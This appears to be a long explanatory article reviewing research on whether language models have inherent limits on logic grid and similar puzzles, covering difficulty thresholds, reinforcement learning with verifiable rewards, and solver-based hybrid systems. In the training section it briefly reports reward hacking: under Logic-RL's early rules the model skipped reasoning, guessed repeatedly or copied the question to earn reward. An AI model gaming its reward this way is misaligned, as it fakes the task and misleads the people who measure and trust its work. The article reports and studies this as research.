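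GPT-4o barely improved on ZebraLogic when Lin and colleagues asked it to find its own mistakes. Reasoning models check their work much more, as Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*. In their study, GPT-5.2 split open models' written reasoning on a grid puzzle called Tents into single claims. GPT-5-mini then identified the earlier claims each one relied on, and a program tested the claims against the puzzle.

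Longer texts contained more checking relative to the reasoning that led to the solution, with a correlation of 0.53. In failed attempts, the first error came earlier and more claims contributed nothing to an answer. The models' checking evidently missed some early errors or failed to undo their effects. The method for inferring reasoning steps is imperfect, since a manual inspection of 200 steps found 75.5% fully correct under a strict standard.

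The second argument thus describes a real risk but does not establish a fixed limit. How far a model gets depends on its error rate and how often it catches its mistakes, and better training could improve both.

### Familiar patterns or a general procedure

The third argument concerns what models learn. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested LLMs on multi-digit multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a standard dynamic programming exercise. They represented each problem as a computation graph, which shows how intermediate results depend on one another. According to Merrill and Sabharwal's summary, GPT-4 did worse as the graphs got deeper. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of computation that resembled their training data and had not necessarily learned a systematic method.

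Saparov and colleagues, in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), examined whether a shortage of training examples explains such failures. They trained small transformers on graph connectivity, for which a program can generate practically unlimited examples. With the right mix of examples, the transformers learned to search, and each layer extended the set of points identified as reachable from a given start. They had more trouble learning the task on larger graphs, and neither extra parameters nor written intermediate steps solved this. These networks were far smaller than commercial LLMs, but the result shows that a method can be hard for a transformer to learn even when the transformer can carry it out in theory.

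Results since then support part of the argument. GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on the famous Einstein puzzle, but its score collapsed when Beyer and Reed replaced the categories, which clearly shows that the model was relying on familiar text. Familiarity cannot explain the high ZebraLogic scores of later models, because a program generated those puzzles at random.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the claims of collapse with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with an OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in a single attempt in May 2026. Models that do this are at least combining steps in new ways. They may still make each deduction by pattern matching, but a procedure also consists of simple rules applied repeatedly. The harder question is whether the model applies the right rule next and keeps track of the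 results as the puzzle grows.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They predicted that as problems grew, a model following a real procedure would get gradually worse, while one relying on pattern matching would fail abruptly. They gave six models nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, Tower of Hanoi and Boolean satisfiability, at five or six levels of difficulty. A program checked every answer.

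Average success fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels, though the pattern varied a lot between puzzles:

- In the Water Jug puzzle, where the solver has to measure out an exact amount of water with two jugs, all six models solved the first three levels. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth, and none solved the fifth.
- On Boolean satisfiability, most models failed from the third level on, but GPT-5 Pro kept succeeding up to the sixth.
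- Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved even the easiest level of Sudoku.
- DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the sixth level of Rubik's Cube, although it failed early on several other puzzles.

The models' uneven performance across puzzles fits the idea that they learn separate tricks for separate puzzles. It would also arise if developers had trained the models more on some puzzles than on others.

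The abruptness is weaker evidence than Utsho and colleagues suggest, because a solver that follows the right procedure can also fail abruptly. Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes at least 2^d − 1 moves with d disks. Utsho and colleagues apply the p^n formula to it themselves. A solver that follows the correct procedure but makes an error on average once in 1,000 moves would succeed 97% of the time with five disks (31 moves), 77% with eight (255 moves), 36% with ten (1,023 moves) and 2% with twelve (4,095 moves), even though its method stays the same.

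A drop in scores between two difficulty levels will look steep if the second is much harder than the first. Utsho and colleagues defined their fifth level as beyond the typical capacity of reasoning models, so low scores there are partly a result of the design.

### Thresholds in the Tents puzzle

The puzzle Tents provides some of the best evidence that the limit lies in the models, because conventional programs solve it easily. In a grid with trees in some cells, the solver places one tent directly beside each tree so that no two tents touch, even diagonally, and each row and column contains a stated number of tents. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses Tents because a known algorithm solves it in time proportional to the number of cells. Tents is NP-complete in its most general form, so this speed presumably applies to the kind of puzzles generated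 for the study, which mostly used the "easy" setting.

None of the four models tested (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba) solved a grid with more than 100 cells. QwQ struggled beyond about 20 to 25 cells, while o3-mini got furthest, solving ten-by-ten grids at its high reasoning setting. On the puzzles they solved, R1 and o3-mini used tokens roughly in proportion to the size of the grid, as expected of a solver that does similar work on each cell.

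On Tents puzzles above 100 cells, o3-mini's reasoning stopped growing and became shorter, which Estermann and Wattenhofer compare to frustration. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Apple researchers, describes a similar rise and fall on other puzzles. However, the other models tested on Tents did not show the drop, and the Tents study cost only about $80 in model fees.

Berdoz, Wattenhofer and colleagues followed this up with newer models and 21 types of grid puzzle, including Tents. They used five examples of each type at each of four difficulty levels, or 105 puzzles per level.

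| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard | Tokens, trivial | Tokens, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 5.7 | 4,154 | 19,862 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 0.0 | 7,695 | 36,787 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 1.0 | 10,602 | 61,307 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 10,257 | 23,609 |

*Puzzles solved in per cent, and average tokens per answer.*

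GPT-5 solved 61 of the 105 "human normal" puzzles but only six of the hard ones. Unlike o3-mini, all four models wrote the most on the hardest level. From "normal" to "hard", Kimi K2 and DeepSeek increased their output by 40% and 36%, GPT-5 by 15% and Qwen by only 2%. Reasoning models therefore do not all reduce their effort as puzzles get harder, although in some of them it levels off.

Berdoz and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of fundamental limits that more computation alone will not remove. Their data only partly support this. Kimi K2 used about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on hard puzzles and did no better, but the two models differ in much more than the number of tokens they used. To measure the effect of extra computation, researchers would have to vary the token allowance for the same model.

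### "Logical Phase Transitions"

In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of a fixed threshold, comparing the collapse in accuracy to water freezing at a critical temperature. Each of their problems consists of premises and a statement that the model must label true, false or uncertain, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

A problem's difficulty score is the square root of a weighted sum of its logical operations and inference steps, with harder operations given more weight. "And" and "or" count 1 each, negations and words such as "all" or "some" count 2, "if ... then" counts 3, and "either ... or, but not both" counts 3.5. Each inference step adds 2. A problem with one "if ... then", one "either ... or, but not both" and two inference steps scores √(3 + 3.5 + 4), or about 3.2.

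Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models, from Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters to DeepSeek V3.1, and sorted the results into nine bins of rising difficulty.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 100.0 | 94.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 | 79.0 | 70.1 | 45.5 | 32.0 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.3 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 59.6 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 46.9 |
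| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.0 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 82.6 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 59.1 | 53.5 | 43.5 |
| Gemma3-1B | 55.2 | 46.3 | 40.3 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 34.6 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 33.3 |

*Accuracy in per cent by difficulty bin.*

Qwen3-14B fits the description, dropping from 70.1% to 45.5% between the sixth and seventh bins. The curves for DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini look more like a slope, so the comparison with freezing water is too strong for them. Neither loses more than 13 points from one bin to the next, and both stay above the guessing rate in the hardest bin.

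The researchers then tried to move the threshold by asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step and by training it further in stages of rising difficulty. Both changes raised accuracy at most levels, but the steep decline began at about the same level. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the threshold comes from intrinsic properties of current architectures and of how models produce their answers.

The test covers a narrow range of conditions, though. In the analysis of answer lengths, no answer exceeded 415 tokens, less than a tenth of what o1-preview used on an average ZebraLogic puzzle. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems give reason to expect a limit on sequential work to show in chains that short. The extra training was also limited to one pass over the data, for a single model of seven billion parameters.

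Another paper from the same group is evidence against a fixed threshold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning*, had the model work out what a statement means before reasoning about it. The model places the statement among six related claims, such as "all cats are calm", "no cats are calm" and "some cats are calm and some are not". It then tries to prove both the statement and its negation, and checks the outcomes against each other. Average accuracy rose by only 2.4 to 2.7 points across three models, but it began to decline at a substantially higher level of problem complexity. If reorganizing the work can delay the decline, the earlier threshold was at least partly a result of how the model approached the task.

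### What any solver with limited resources would show

Any solver with limited resources has a difficulty threshold. A SAT solver that has to give up after 1,000 conflicts will solve nearly all puzzles up to a certain difficulty and almost none well beyond it. If the work doubles with each added house, raising that limit tenfold lets the solver handle only about three more houses. A person with 15 minutes could probably finish a four-by-four puzzle but would run out of time on a six-by-six. Some thresholds come from the problem rather than the solver. Random satisfiability formulas with three terms per clause are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable, as Utsho and colleagues note, whichever program tries to solve them.

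Researchers can attribute the limit to language models in particular only if the models behave in ways that a conventional solver with similar resources would not. One example is failure on a problem that takes little computation to solve. Every model Estermann and Wattenhofer tested failed on Tents puzzles with more than 100 cells, although a program needs little computation for a 100-cell grid. Another example would be shorter reasoning on harder puzzles when the model still has tokens to spare, because a solver does not stop searching when a puzzle gets harder. So far, some reasoning models have shown this pattern and others have not, and developers may have caused it by rewarding short answers.

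Language models and symbolic solvers differ more clearly in their sensitivity to wording. Renaming the residents or changing the drinks does not affect whether Z3 can solve a puzzle, because it treats "Eric" and "Arnold" as interchangeable labels. Language models have done worse on logically identical puzzles with unfamiliar categories. But this weakness can't explain why their accuracy falls as puzzles get larger when the wording stays the same.

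The most direct evidence of an inherent limit would be a threshold that stayed fixed as models received more tokens and better training. On ZebraLogic the threshold moved, since the best models of mid-2025 solved most of the X-Large puzzles. Earlier models' failures at that size therefore did not come from an inherent limit of transformers, though there may be one at larger sizes.

The remaining possibility is that models become less reliable the longer they reason. A SAT solver is as reliable on its millionth step as on its first. If a language model makes mistakes more often after 20,000 tokens than after 200, even on equally simple deductions, extra tokens will help less and less, and p^n will overstate its chance of solving long puzzles. None of these experiments tested this, which would require keeping the difficulty of a single deduction constant while varying the amount of reasoning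 before it.

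## The case that the models lacked the right training

A model may become less reliable over a long answer because it has had little practice at writing one. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with enough room to write can carry out a search. Supporters of the training explanation conclude that the models of 2024 failed on large puzzles because nobody had taught them to test a guess and go back when it fails. Their training text mostly presented finished solutions. When researchers reward models for solving puzzles, the models start to search and check their work, often without being shown how.

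### What finished text leaves out

An LLM first learns by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. People usually write up a solution after they have found it. In the puzzle where Eric lives at one end of the row, someone solving it on paper might put Eric in house 1, find no room for Peter, and erase the entries. The published solution would probably start with Eric in house 3, perhaps with a remark on why house 1 fails.

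A model trained on finished solutions practises stating the right house without seeing how the writer found it. On a new puzzle, it has to guess at that step. Finished solutions also rarely show a writer making a wrong guess and then backtracking, so the model tends to continue from a wrong guess as if it were right.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stream of Search (SoS)* that language models are "rarely shown fruitful mistakes while training". To test this, they recorded search programs' attempts at problems as text, dead ends included, and trained a transformer from scratch on the records. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the training set had 500,000 records, of which only 57% ended in a correct solution. The model still searched 25% more accurately than models trained only on the best path to each solution. After further training, it solved 36% of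 the problems it had previously failed, including some that none of the search programs could solve.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result on synthetic school mathematics problems. A model trained on error-free solutions got 78% right. Letting it rewrite a step whenever it detected an error raised this to only 80%. A model trained on solutions containing wrong steps and their corrections got 95%.

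A model trained on text that contains mistakes won't necessarily make the same mistakes. Suppose that at some point in a puzzle, half the steps in the training text are wrong, spread evenly over eight possible errors, and the other half are split evenly between two correct options. Each error appears about 6% of the time and each correct step 25%, so a model that picks the most probable continuation picks a correct one.

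However, the record of an exhaustive search can be too long for a transformer to take in. According to *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues therefore used programs that follow rules of thumb. These programs produce shorter records but search less well. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it doesn't need prewritten records.

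### How reinforcement learning on puzzles works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer, and the model works out for itself how to reach it. Training on puzzles repeats these steps many times:

1. A program generates a puzzle with a known solution and turns it into text. Settings such as the number of houses control the difficulty.
2. The model writes several answers to the puzzle, typically 8 or 16, by random sampling.
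3. A second program, the verifier, extracts each final answer and checks it. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 for anything else.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in the better answers become more probable and those in the worse answers less probable.
5. Once the model solves most puzzles at the current level, the generator moves on to harder ones.

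A common version of step 4 scores each answer by its advantage, A = (R − mean) / standard deviation, where R is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation come from all answers to the same puzzle. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can shift the probability of any token.

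If a model's eight answers to a puzzle are all wrong or all right, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the puzzle, so the difficulty has to match the model's ability. In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) capped the difficulty at the hardest settings where DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini solved a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. They made the puzzles easier for a model with seven billion parameters, but its accuracy stayed at zero on eight of their 35 puzzle types, so they dropped those types from its training.

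This procedure can teach backtracking without worked examples of it. Suppose a model usually commits to its first guess but occasionally tests a second one, and is correct more often when it does. Each update then makes testing a second guess slightly more likely. The model must do this occasionally from the start, though, because the reward can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs.

The verifier has to be strict because training rewards any output that passes. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that under their early rules the model skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or copied the question into the space for reasoning. They responded by adding a separate format reward of +1 if the answer had the required structure and −1 if it didn't. A fully correct solution then earned another 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2.

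Generated puzzles can contain errors too. In *AutoLogi* (2025), where a language model wrote both the puzzles and the checking programs, about 3% of the checks gave wrong results. Logic grid puzzles are less prone to such errors because each has one solution, which is known when the puzzle is generated.

### Knights and knaves

Xie and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on knights-and-knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which. In one of their examples, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

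Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then Oliver is a knave, so "Oliver is a knight" and "Zoey is a knave" are both false. Oliver's claim that the two are true in exactly the same cases is therefore true, which is a contradiction because a knave cannot tell the truth. So Zoey is a knave. Her statement is false, which makes Oliver a knight, and his statement is true, as it should be. As in the puzzle about Eric, the solver has to make an assumption, follow it and drop it when it fails.

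The training set contained fewer than 5,000 puzzles, with three to seven characters each. Average accuracy across puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%.

| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 49 | 40 | 25 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 99 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 80 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 57 | 49 | 32 | 23 | 21 | 11 |
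| o1 | 83 | 51 | 38 | 38 | 35 | 30 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 73 | 77 | 78 | 75 | 88 | 83 |
| o3-mini (high) | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 89 | 83 |

*Puzzle accuracy in per cent, by number of characters.*

After training, the small model beat o1 at every puzzle size, including eight characters, which it had never seen in training. Over the first 1,000 steps, its answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and it began to test both possibilities for a character and to check every statement before answering. Xie and colleagues had included no examples of these behaviors in the training set.

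Words such as "check" and "verify" gradually became more frequent, and some self-checking had appeared by the tenth step. The model had probably picked up the habit from its original training text but seldom used it. Finished text may therefore contain enough backtracking for a model to know of it, but not enough for the model to do it routinely.

Longer answers alone did not produce the gains. In two training runs with different settings, one model's accuracy improved while its answers became slightly shorter, and the other's answers kept getting longer with no improvement in accuracy.

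The puzzles are small, so the result is limited evidence about logic grid puzzles. Eight characters allow 2^8 = 256 combinations, about as many as the 216 possible grids of a three-by-three logic grid puzzle. A solver could list them all within a few thousand tokens. The experiment shows that a small model can quickly learn to search, but doesn't test whether it can keep track of a long search.

### Training on many kinds of puzzle

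Researchers soon extended the method to collections of puzzles. *Enigmata* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and several universities, covers 36 puzzle types, including Sudoku, Minesweeper, knights and knaves, and logic grid puzzles. Each type has its own verifier, and 30 have generators that can produce as many puzzles as needed.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B in two stages. They first had DeepSeek-R1 write eight solutions to each puzzle and trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate a correct one. They then applied reinforcement learning. Half of the problems in each stage were mathematics.

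| Model | All puzzles | Logic | Grid | Search | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | 12.6 | 46.4 | 15.3 | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| After imitating R1 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 39.3 | 18.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.6 | 90.2 | 62.6 | 70.4 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.2 | 71.4 | 51.1 | 38.4 | 19.5 |
| o3-mini (high) | 59.9 | 74.3 | 65.5 | 61.5 | 29.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent on the Enigmata test set. The logic group includes logic grid puzzles.*

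Training on R1's solutions brought the model almost exactly to R1's level in each of these groups. R1 is a reasoning model, so its solutions contain wrong turns and checks that finished text leaves out. Reinforcement learning then took the model well past R1, raising its score from 71.6% to 90.2% on logic puzzles and from 39.3% to 70.4% on search puzzles.

Some puzzles required both training on worked solutions and reinforcement learning. On Light Up, in which the solver places lamps to illuminate a grid, reinforcement learning on a mixture of puzzles failed when the model had not first seen worked solutions. A model that never solves a puzzle gets no useful reward, and worked solutions can help it reach its first successes.

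Liu and colleagues, working with the Chinese company MiniMax, skipped the imitation stage and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 base models, which had learned only to continue text, on SynLogic puzzles. The 7B model, trained on about 16,000 easier puzzles, improved from 2.8% to 44.4% on new puzzles of the same kinds. The 32B model, trained on about 33,000 harder ones, improved from 1.6% to 52.9%, compared with 33.0% for a model of the same size that had learned from R1's answers. The average answer grew to about 2,500 tokens for the smaller model and 4,000 for the larger.

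Flawed puzzles can make scores on such collections unreliable. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reused Enigmata only after making substantial corrections. It removed the crosswords because they contained made-up filler letters and 84.8% of the clue-answer pairs in the test set also appeared in the training set. Crosswords are one of Enigmata's 36 puzzle types, so these flaws don't explain the gains on logic puzzles.

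### How training cost grows with depth

These experiments raised scores on particular puzzle sets but did not measure how much more training harder puzzles require. If the amount of training needed doubled with each extra step of reasoning, it would soon exceed what developers could provide, and the models would have a practical limit even if they could in theory learn to solve harder puzzles.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the training required, using a puzzle generator called ScaleLogic. One of the team, Abulhair Saparov, led the earlier study in which small transformers had trouble learning to search larger graphs.

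Each ScaleLogic puzzle lists facts and rules about invented attributes, followed by four candidate conclusions. Only one can be derived, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The generator builds a complete proof for each candidate, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one fact or rule. Every candidate looks equally plausible, so the model has to search for a proof of each. A puzzle's depth is the number of inferences on the longest path from the facts to the conclusion.

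Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, with its thinking mode off. For each target depth D, they typically generated 100,000 puzzles with depths from 1 to D and used each puzzle once. They counted the training steps T needed to reach 90% accuracy on new puzzles and found that T grew in proportion to D^γ. They repeated this for five versions of the logic, each adding one kind of rule to the previous version.

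| Rule added | Example | γ | Extra training if depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| If–then | If Alice is a cat, Alice is a mammal | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| And | If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, Alice is a mammal | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Not | If Alice is a mammal, Alice is not a bird | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Or | If Alice is a pet, Alice is a cat or a dog | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| For all | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

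*The last column is 2^γ.*

Wang and colleagues use "expressiveness" to mean the range of proofs that a logic's rules allow. With if–then rules alone, solving a puzzle is like following a path through one-way links, and each extra unit of depth requires roughly the same amount of additional training. With "and", the model must establish several premises before it can apply a rule. With "or", it must rule out alternatives or follow them to a common conclusion. With "for all", it must also decide which person to apply a rule to.

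Length doesn't explain the difference, although richer logic does make the text longer. If–then puzzles of depth 96 took about 3,000 tokens to state, and the model reached 90% in 80 steps. Puzzles of depth 8 with all five kinds of rule took only 744 tokens, but the model needed 98 steps to reach 90%. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the if–then rules with empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False", γ stayed close to 1.

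In every version the power law fitted better than an exponential curve, which means that the resources needed to reach greater depth grew at a manageable rate. This is the study's strongest evidence for the training explanation. However, the greatest training depth with all five kinds of rule was 14, and Wang and colleagues present the formula as a description of the depths they tested, without claiming that it holds at much greater ones.

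Logic grid puzzles probably belong near the end of the table that requires the most training. The rule that every drink belongs to some house is an "or" over houses, and "somewhere to the left of" leaves several positions open. The puzzles also often require reasoning by contradiction, where the solver assumes a statement and shows that it fails, and ScaleLogic's proofs contain none. No one has measured how the amount of training needed grows for puzzles that require many such assumptions, and NP-completeness gives reason to expect a steeper rise in the worst cases.

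### What the model has to practise

The choice and order of training puzzles considerably affected how much training the models needed. In the version with "if–then" and "and", Wang and colleagues compared three methods. Training only on puzzles of the target depth gave γ = 2.36, and a mixture of all depths up to the target gave 1.70. A curriculum that started with shallow puzzles and added depth whenever the model solved 70% of its current ones gave 1.33. Models that started with the hardest puzzles took longer to move from short answers to lengthy reasoning.

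The reward also had to depend on correctness, since exposure to the puzzles alone taught the model almost nothing. Wang and colleagues repeated the training on puzzles of up to depth 8 with all five kinds of rule, but gave rewards at random or only for the right format. The untrained model scored 34.4%. It reached 32.2% with random rewards, 37.4% with format rewards and 90.3% with rewards for correct answers. Its answers grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600 with correctness rewards and became shorter with the other two.

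Another copy of the model, trained to imitate 100,000 complete, correct proofs with no failed attempts, scored 97.3% on new puzzles of the same kind, compared with 90.3% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. So a model can learn one type of puzzle from finished solutions alone, if it sees enough of them. But the imitating model made only 6.6 definite statements in an average correct answer, against 50.5 for the other, because it mostly wrote down the proof while the other explored. The imitating model also became much worse at everything else the researchers tested, including ZebraLogic.

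Imitating finished text can thus teach a model to solve some puzzles, contrary to the simplest version of the training argument. It seems to teach a direct method that works for familiar puzzles, but it gives the model little practice at finding a method when it doesn't have one.

### The comparison at depth 28

Wang and colleagues gave the puzzles with all five kinds of rule to six larger models that had not been trained on ScaleLogic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about chance by depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1's by depth 20. The four reasoning models, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, did better but declined markedly beyond depth 12. At depth 28, the four-billion-parameter model trained on ScaleLogic solved 40% of the puzzles. Only Qwen3.5-397B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters, matched it.

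The result shows how much targeted training can make up for size, but 40% is a low score when guessing gives 25%. If the model solved some puzzles and guessed on the rest, it solved only about 20% of the puzzles. The larger models also attempted just 30 puzzles at each depth, too few for small differences between their scores to mean much. The small model had trained on this exact format, which was new to the larger ones. But depth 28 was twice the greatest depth in the small model's training, so it wasn't just repeating puzzles of a familiar size.

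### The Qwen3 jump as evidence

Qwen3-235B's ZebraLogic score jumped in July 2025 with no change in the model's size, which is strong evidence that such a network can learn to solve most puzzles with up to six houses and six attributes. It is much weaker evidence about which training caused the improvement, because Qwen does not disclose the training data or the answer lengths in its model card.

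The update could have taught the model to reason at greater length on any problem. Its other scores support this. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 55.4% on the mathematics competition HMMT, and from 4.3% to 41.8% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Practice at logic grid puzzles is unlikely to explain the gain in mathematics.

The training may also have included logic grid puzzles. Enigmata and SynLogic, which both appeared in May 2025, two months before the new model, contain them. Liu and colleagues generated 33 of SynLogic's puzzle types but took its logic grid puzzles from the ZebraLogic team's earlier release, and they also included existing ARC-AGI puzzles. *AutoLogi* found that training on synthetic puzzles improved models' reasoning, and several of its researchers also worked on Qwen's models. This evidence is circumstantial, and nothing public shows that Qwen used any of these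 collections.

If the model practised on newly generated logic grid puzzles, its score is still evidence against an inherent limit at these sizes, because each test puzzle requires its own chain of deductions. The score would be weaker evidence of general reasoning. If the model saw the benchmark's own puzzles in training, its score would be poor evidence on both questions.

### Narrow skills and the remaining decline

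One objection is that reinforcement learning on puzzles teaches only one format. The evidence is mixed, and the amount and variety of training seem to matter. In *Enigmata*, too much puzzle training made the 32B model forget some of what it had learned earlier. Puzzle training also did not improve that model's mathematics, although a much larger ByteDance model improved slightly. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* expanded 400 puzzle families to 953, with 21,389 checkable puzzles, and the more varied set trained models better. Logic-RL's model improved at competition mathematics, and the ScaleLogic model gained about ten percentage points on a multiple-choice version of ZebraLogic, a format it had not trained on.

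The narrower claim, that models fail at logic grid puzzles because they lacked practice, does not depend on whether the skill transfers to other tasks. A model that improves greatly after practising these puzzles must have lacked practice.

The other objection, that every trained model still gets worse as puzzles grow, is harder to answer. The accuracy of Logic-RL's model fell from 99% on puzzles with three characters to 67% on puzzles with eight. Wang and colleagues found that even the models with the deepest training fell to the guessing rate at about three times their training depth. Supporters of the training explanation can reply that training to a greater depth consistently extended the range of depths a model could handle, so the point of collapse depended on the training as well as on the network.

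But each increase in depth takes more training. With all five kinds of rule, the model needed 414 training steps to reach 90% at depth 14. If the power law continued to hold, the model would need about 2,500 steps for depth 28 and 15,000 for depth 56. A larger network helps only a little, since the power law's exponent, γ, was 2.53 for Qwen3-8B and 2.60 for the 4B model. A program that follows the rules exactly needs no training at any depth, and Wang and colleagues used one such program, Z3, to confirm that the answers to their puzzles were correct.

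## The case for handing the search to a symbolic solver

Supporters of hybrid systems, also called neuro-symbolic systems, want to divide the work of solving a logic grid puzzle between an LLM and a symbolic solver such as Z3. The LLM turns the clues into formal constraints, because Z3 cannot read English. Z3 then searches for the grid that satisfies them, a step where LLMs often go wrong and Z3 follows the rules correctly without any training.

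Handing the search to a solver makes the model's task much shorter. The model translates each clue once, however many guesses the search takes, and a typical ZebraLogic puzzle has about ten clues. If the model gets each clue right with probability 0.998, it gets all ten right 98% of the time. The solver also guarantees, as no LLM can, that any grid it returns satisfies every constraint it received. But this guarantee doesn't cover the translation, so the case for using a solver depends on how accurately the model turns clues into constraints.

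### Early hybrid systems

Logic-LM and SatLM, both from 2023, established the approach in which an LLM translates a problem from English into a formal specification and a solver works out the answer. Logic-LM can also pass the solver's feedback to the model for another try. SatLM leaves the solver to both plan and carry out the reasoning.

Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral (2025), in *Logic.py*, applied the idea to ZebraLogic. In their system, the model writes in a small language based on Python. It first describes the form of a solution, such as a list of six houses, each with a number from 1 to 6 and a unique name. It then writes a function that tests a finished solution against the clues. For the clue that Bob uses a Xiaomi Mi 11, the function picks an unspecified house, assumes that Bob lives there, and requires the phone there to be a Xiaomi Mi 11.

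A program converts the function into C and passes it to CBMC, a tool that finds bugs in C code by looking for inputs that make a program fail. Kesseli and colleagues add a statement that always fails, which the program reaches only if the grid passes every test. The input that CBMC finds is therefore the solution to the puzzle.

With this system, Llama-3.1-70B's score on ZebraLogic rose from 24.9% to 91.4%, ten points above o1's, with no change to the network. When the model wrote invalid code or contradictory constraints, the system started again without giving the model feedback on the error. Kesseli and colleagues credit the design of the Logic.py language, which needs only the word "Unique" to state that no two houses share a value. The same constraint takes several nested lines in the input language of solvers such as Z3. They contrast their result with an earlier system that had a more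 elaborate procedure for revising translations and raised GPT-4's score from 23.7% to 55.3%. That test used a different set of 114 puzzles, so the comparison is loose.

### The three-house puzzle as an exact cover problem

Skaisgiris and colleagues narrowed the model's task further in their system, NeuralExactCover. The model calls one function from a fixed list for each clue instead of writing code, and the function adds that clue's constraints.

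On the puzzle with Eric, Peter and Arnold, the model would first rewrite the text to add each value's category to its name, so "milk" becomes "drink_milk". It would then make one call to set up the three houses, six clues and three categories, and one more call for each clue. Its instructions are to translate the clues one at a time and not to solve the puzzle.

The functions build an exact cover problem, which has a set of items and a list of options that each cover some of them. The solver has to choose options that together cover every item exactly once. In an example by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, the items are the letters a to g and the options are {c, e}, {a, d, g}, {b, c, f}, {a, d, f}, {b, g} and {d, e, g}. The solution is {c, e}, {a, d, f} and {b, g}.

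In a logic grid puzzle, each clue and each cell is an item, so the three-house puzzle has 15 items. An option for a cell puts one value in it, such as milk in the drink cell of house 3. Nine cells with three possible values each give 27 cell options. An option for a clue is one way of making the clue true.

| Clue | Function called | Options |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arnold does not live in house 1 | `clue_not_property_at_house` | Arnold in 2; Arnold in 3 |
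| 2. Eric drinks milk | `clue_property_at_property` | both in 1; both in 2; both in 3 |
| 3. The photographer does not live in house 1 | `clue_not_property_at_house` | photography in 2; photography in 3 |
| 4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker | `clue_property_directly_left_of_property` | cooking in 1 and milk in 2; cooking in 2 and milk in 3 |
| 5. Arnold drinks water | `clue_property_at_property` | both in 1; both in 2; both in 3 |
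| 6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2 | `clue_not_property_at_house` | milk in 1; milk in 3 |

Each option assigns a house number to every value it includes, and all the chosen options must assign the same number to a given value. Clue 4 puts the milk in house 2 or 3, and clue 6 puts it in house 1 or 3, so it must be in house 3. That determines where Eric and the cook live, and the rest of the grid follows as it did by hand.

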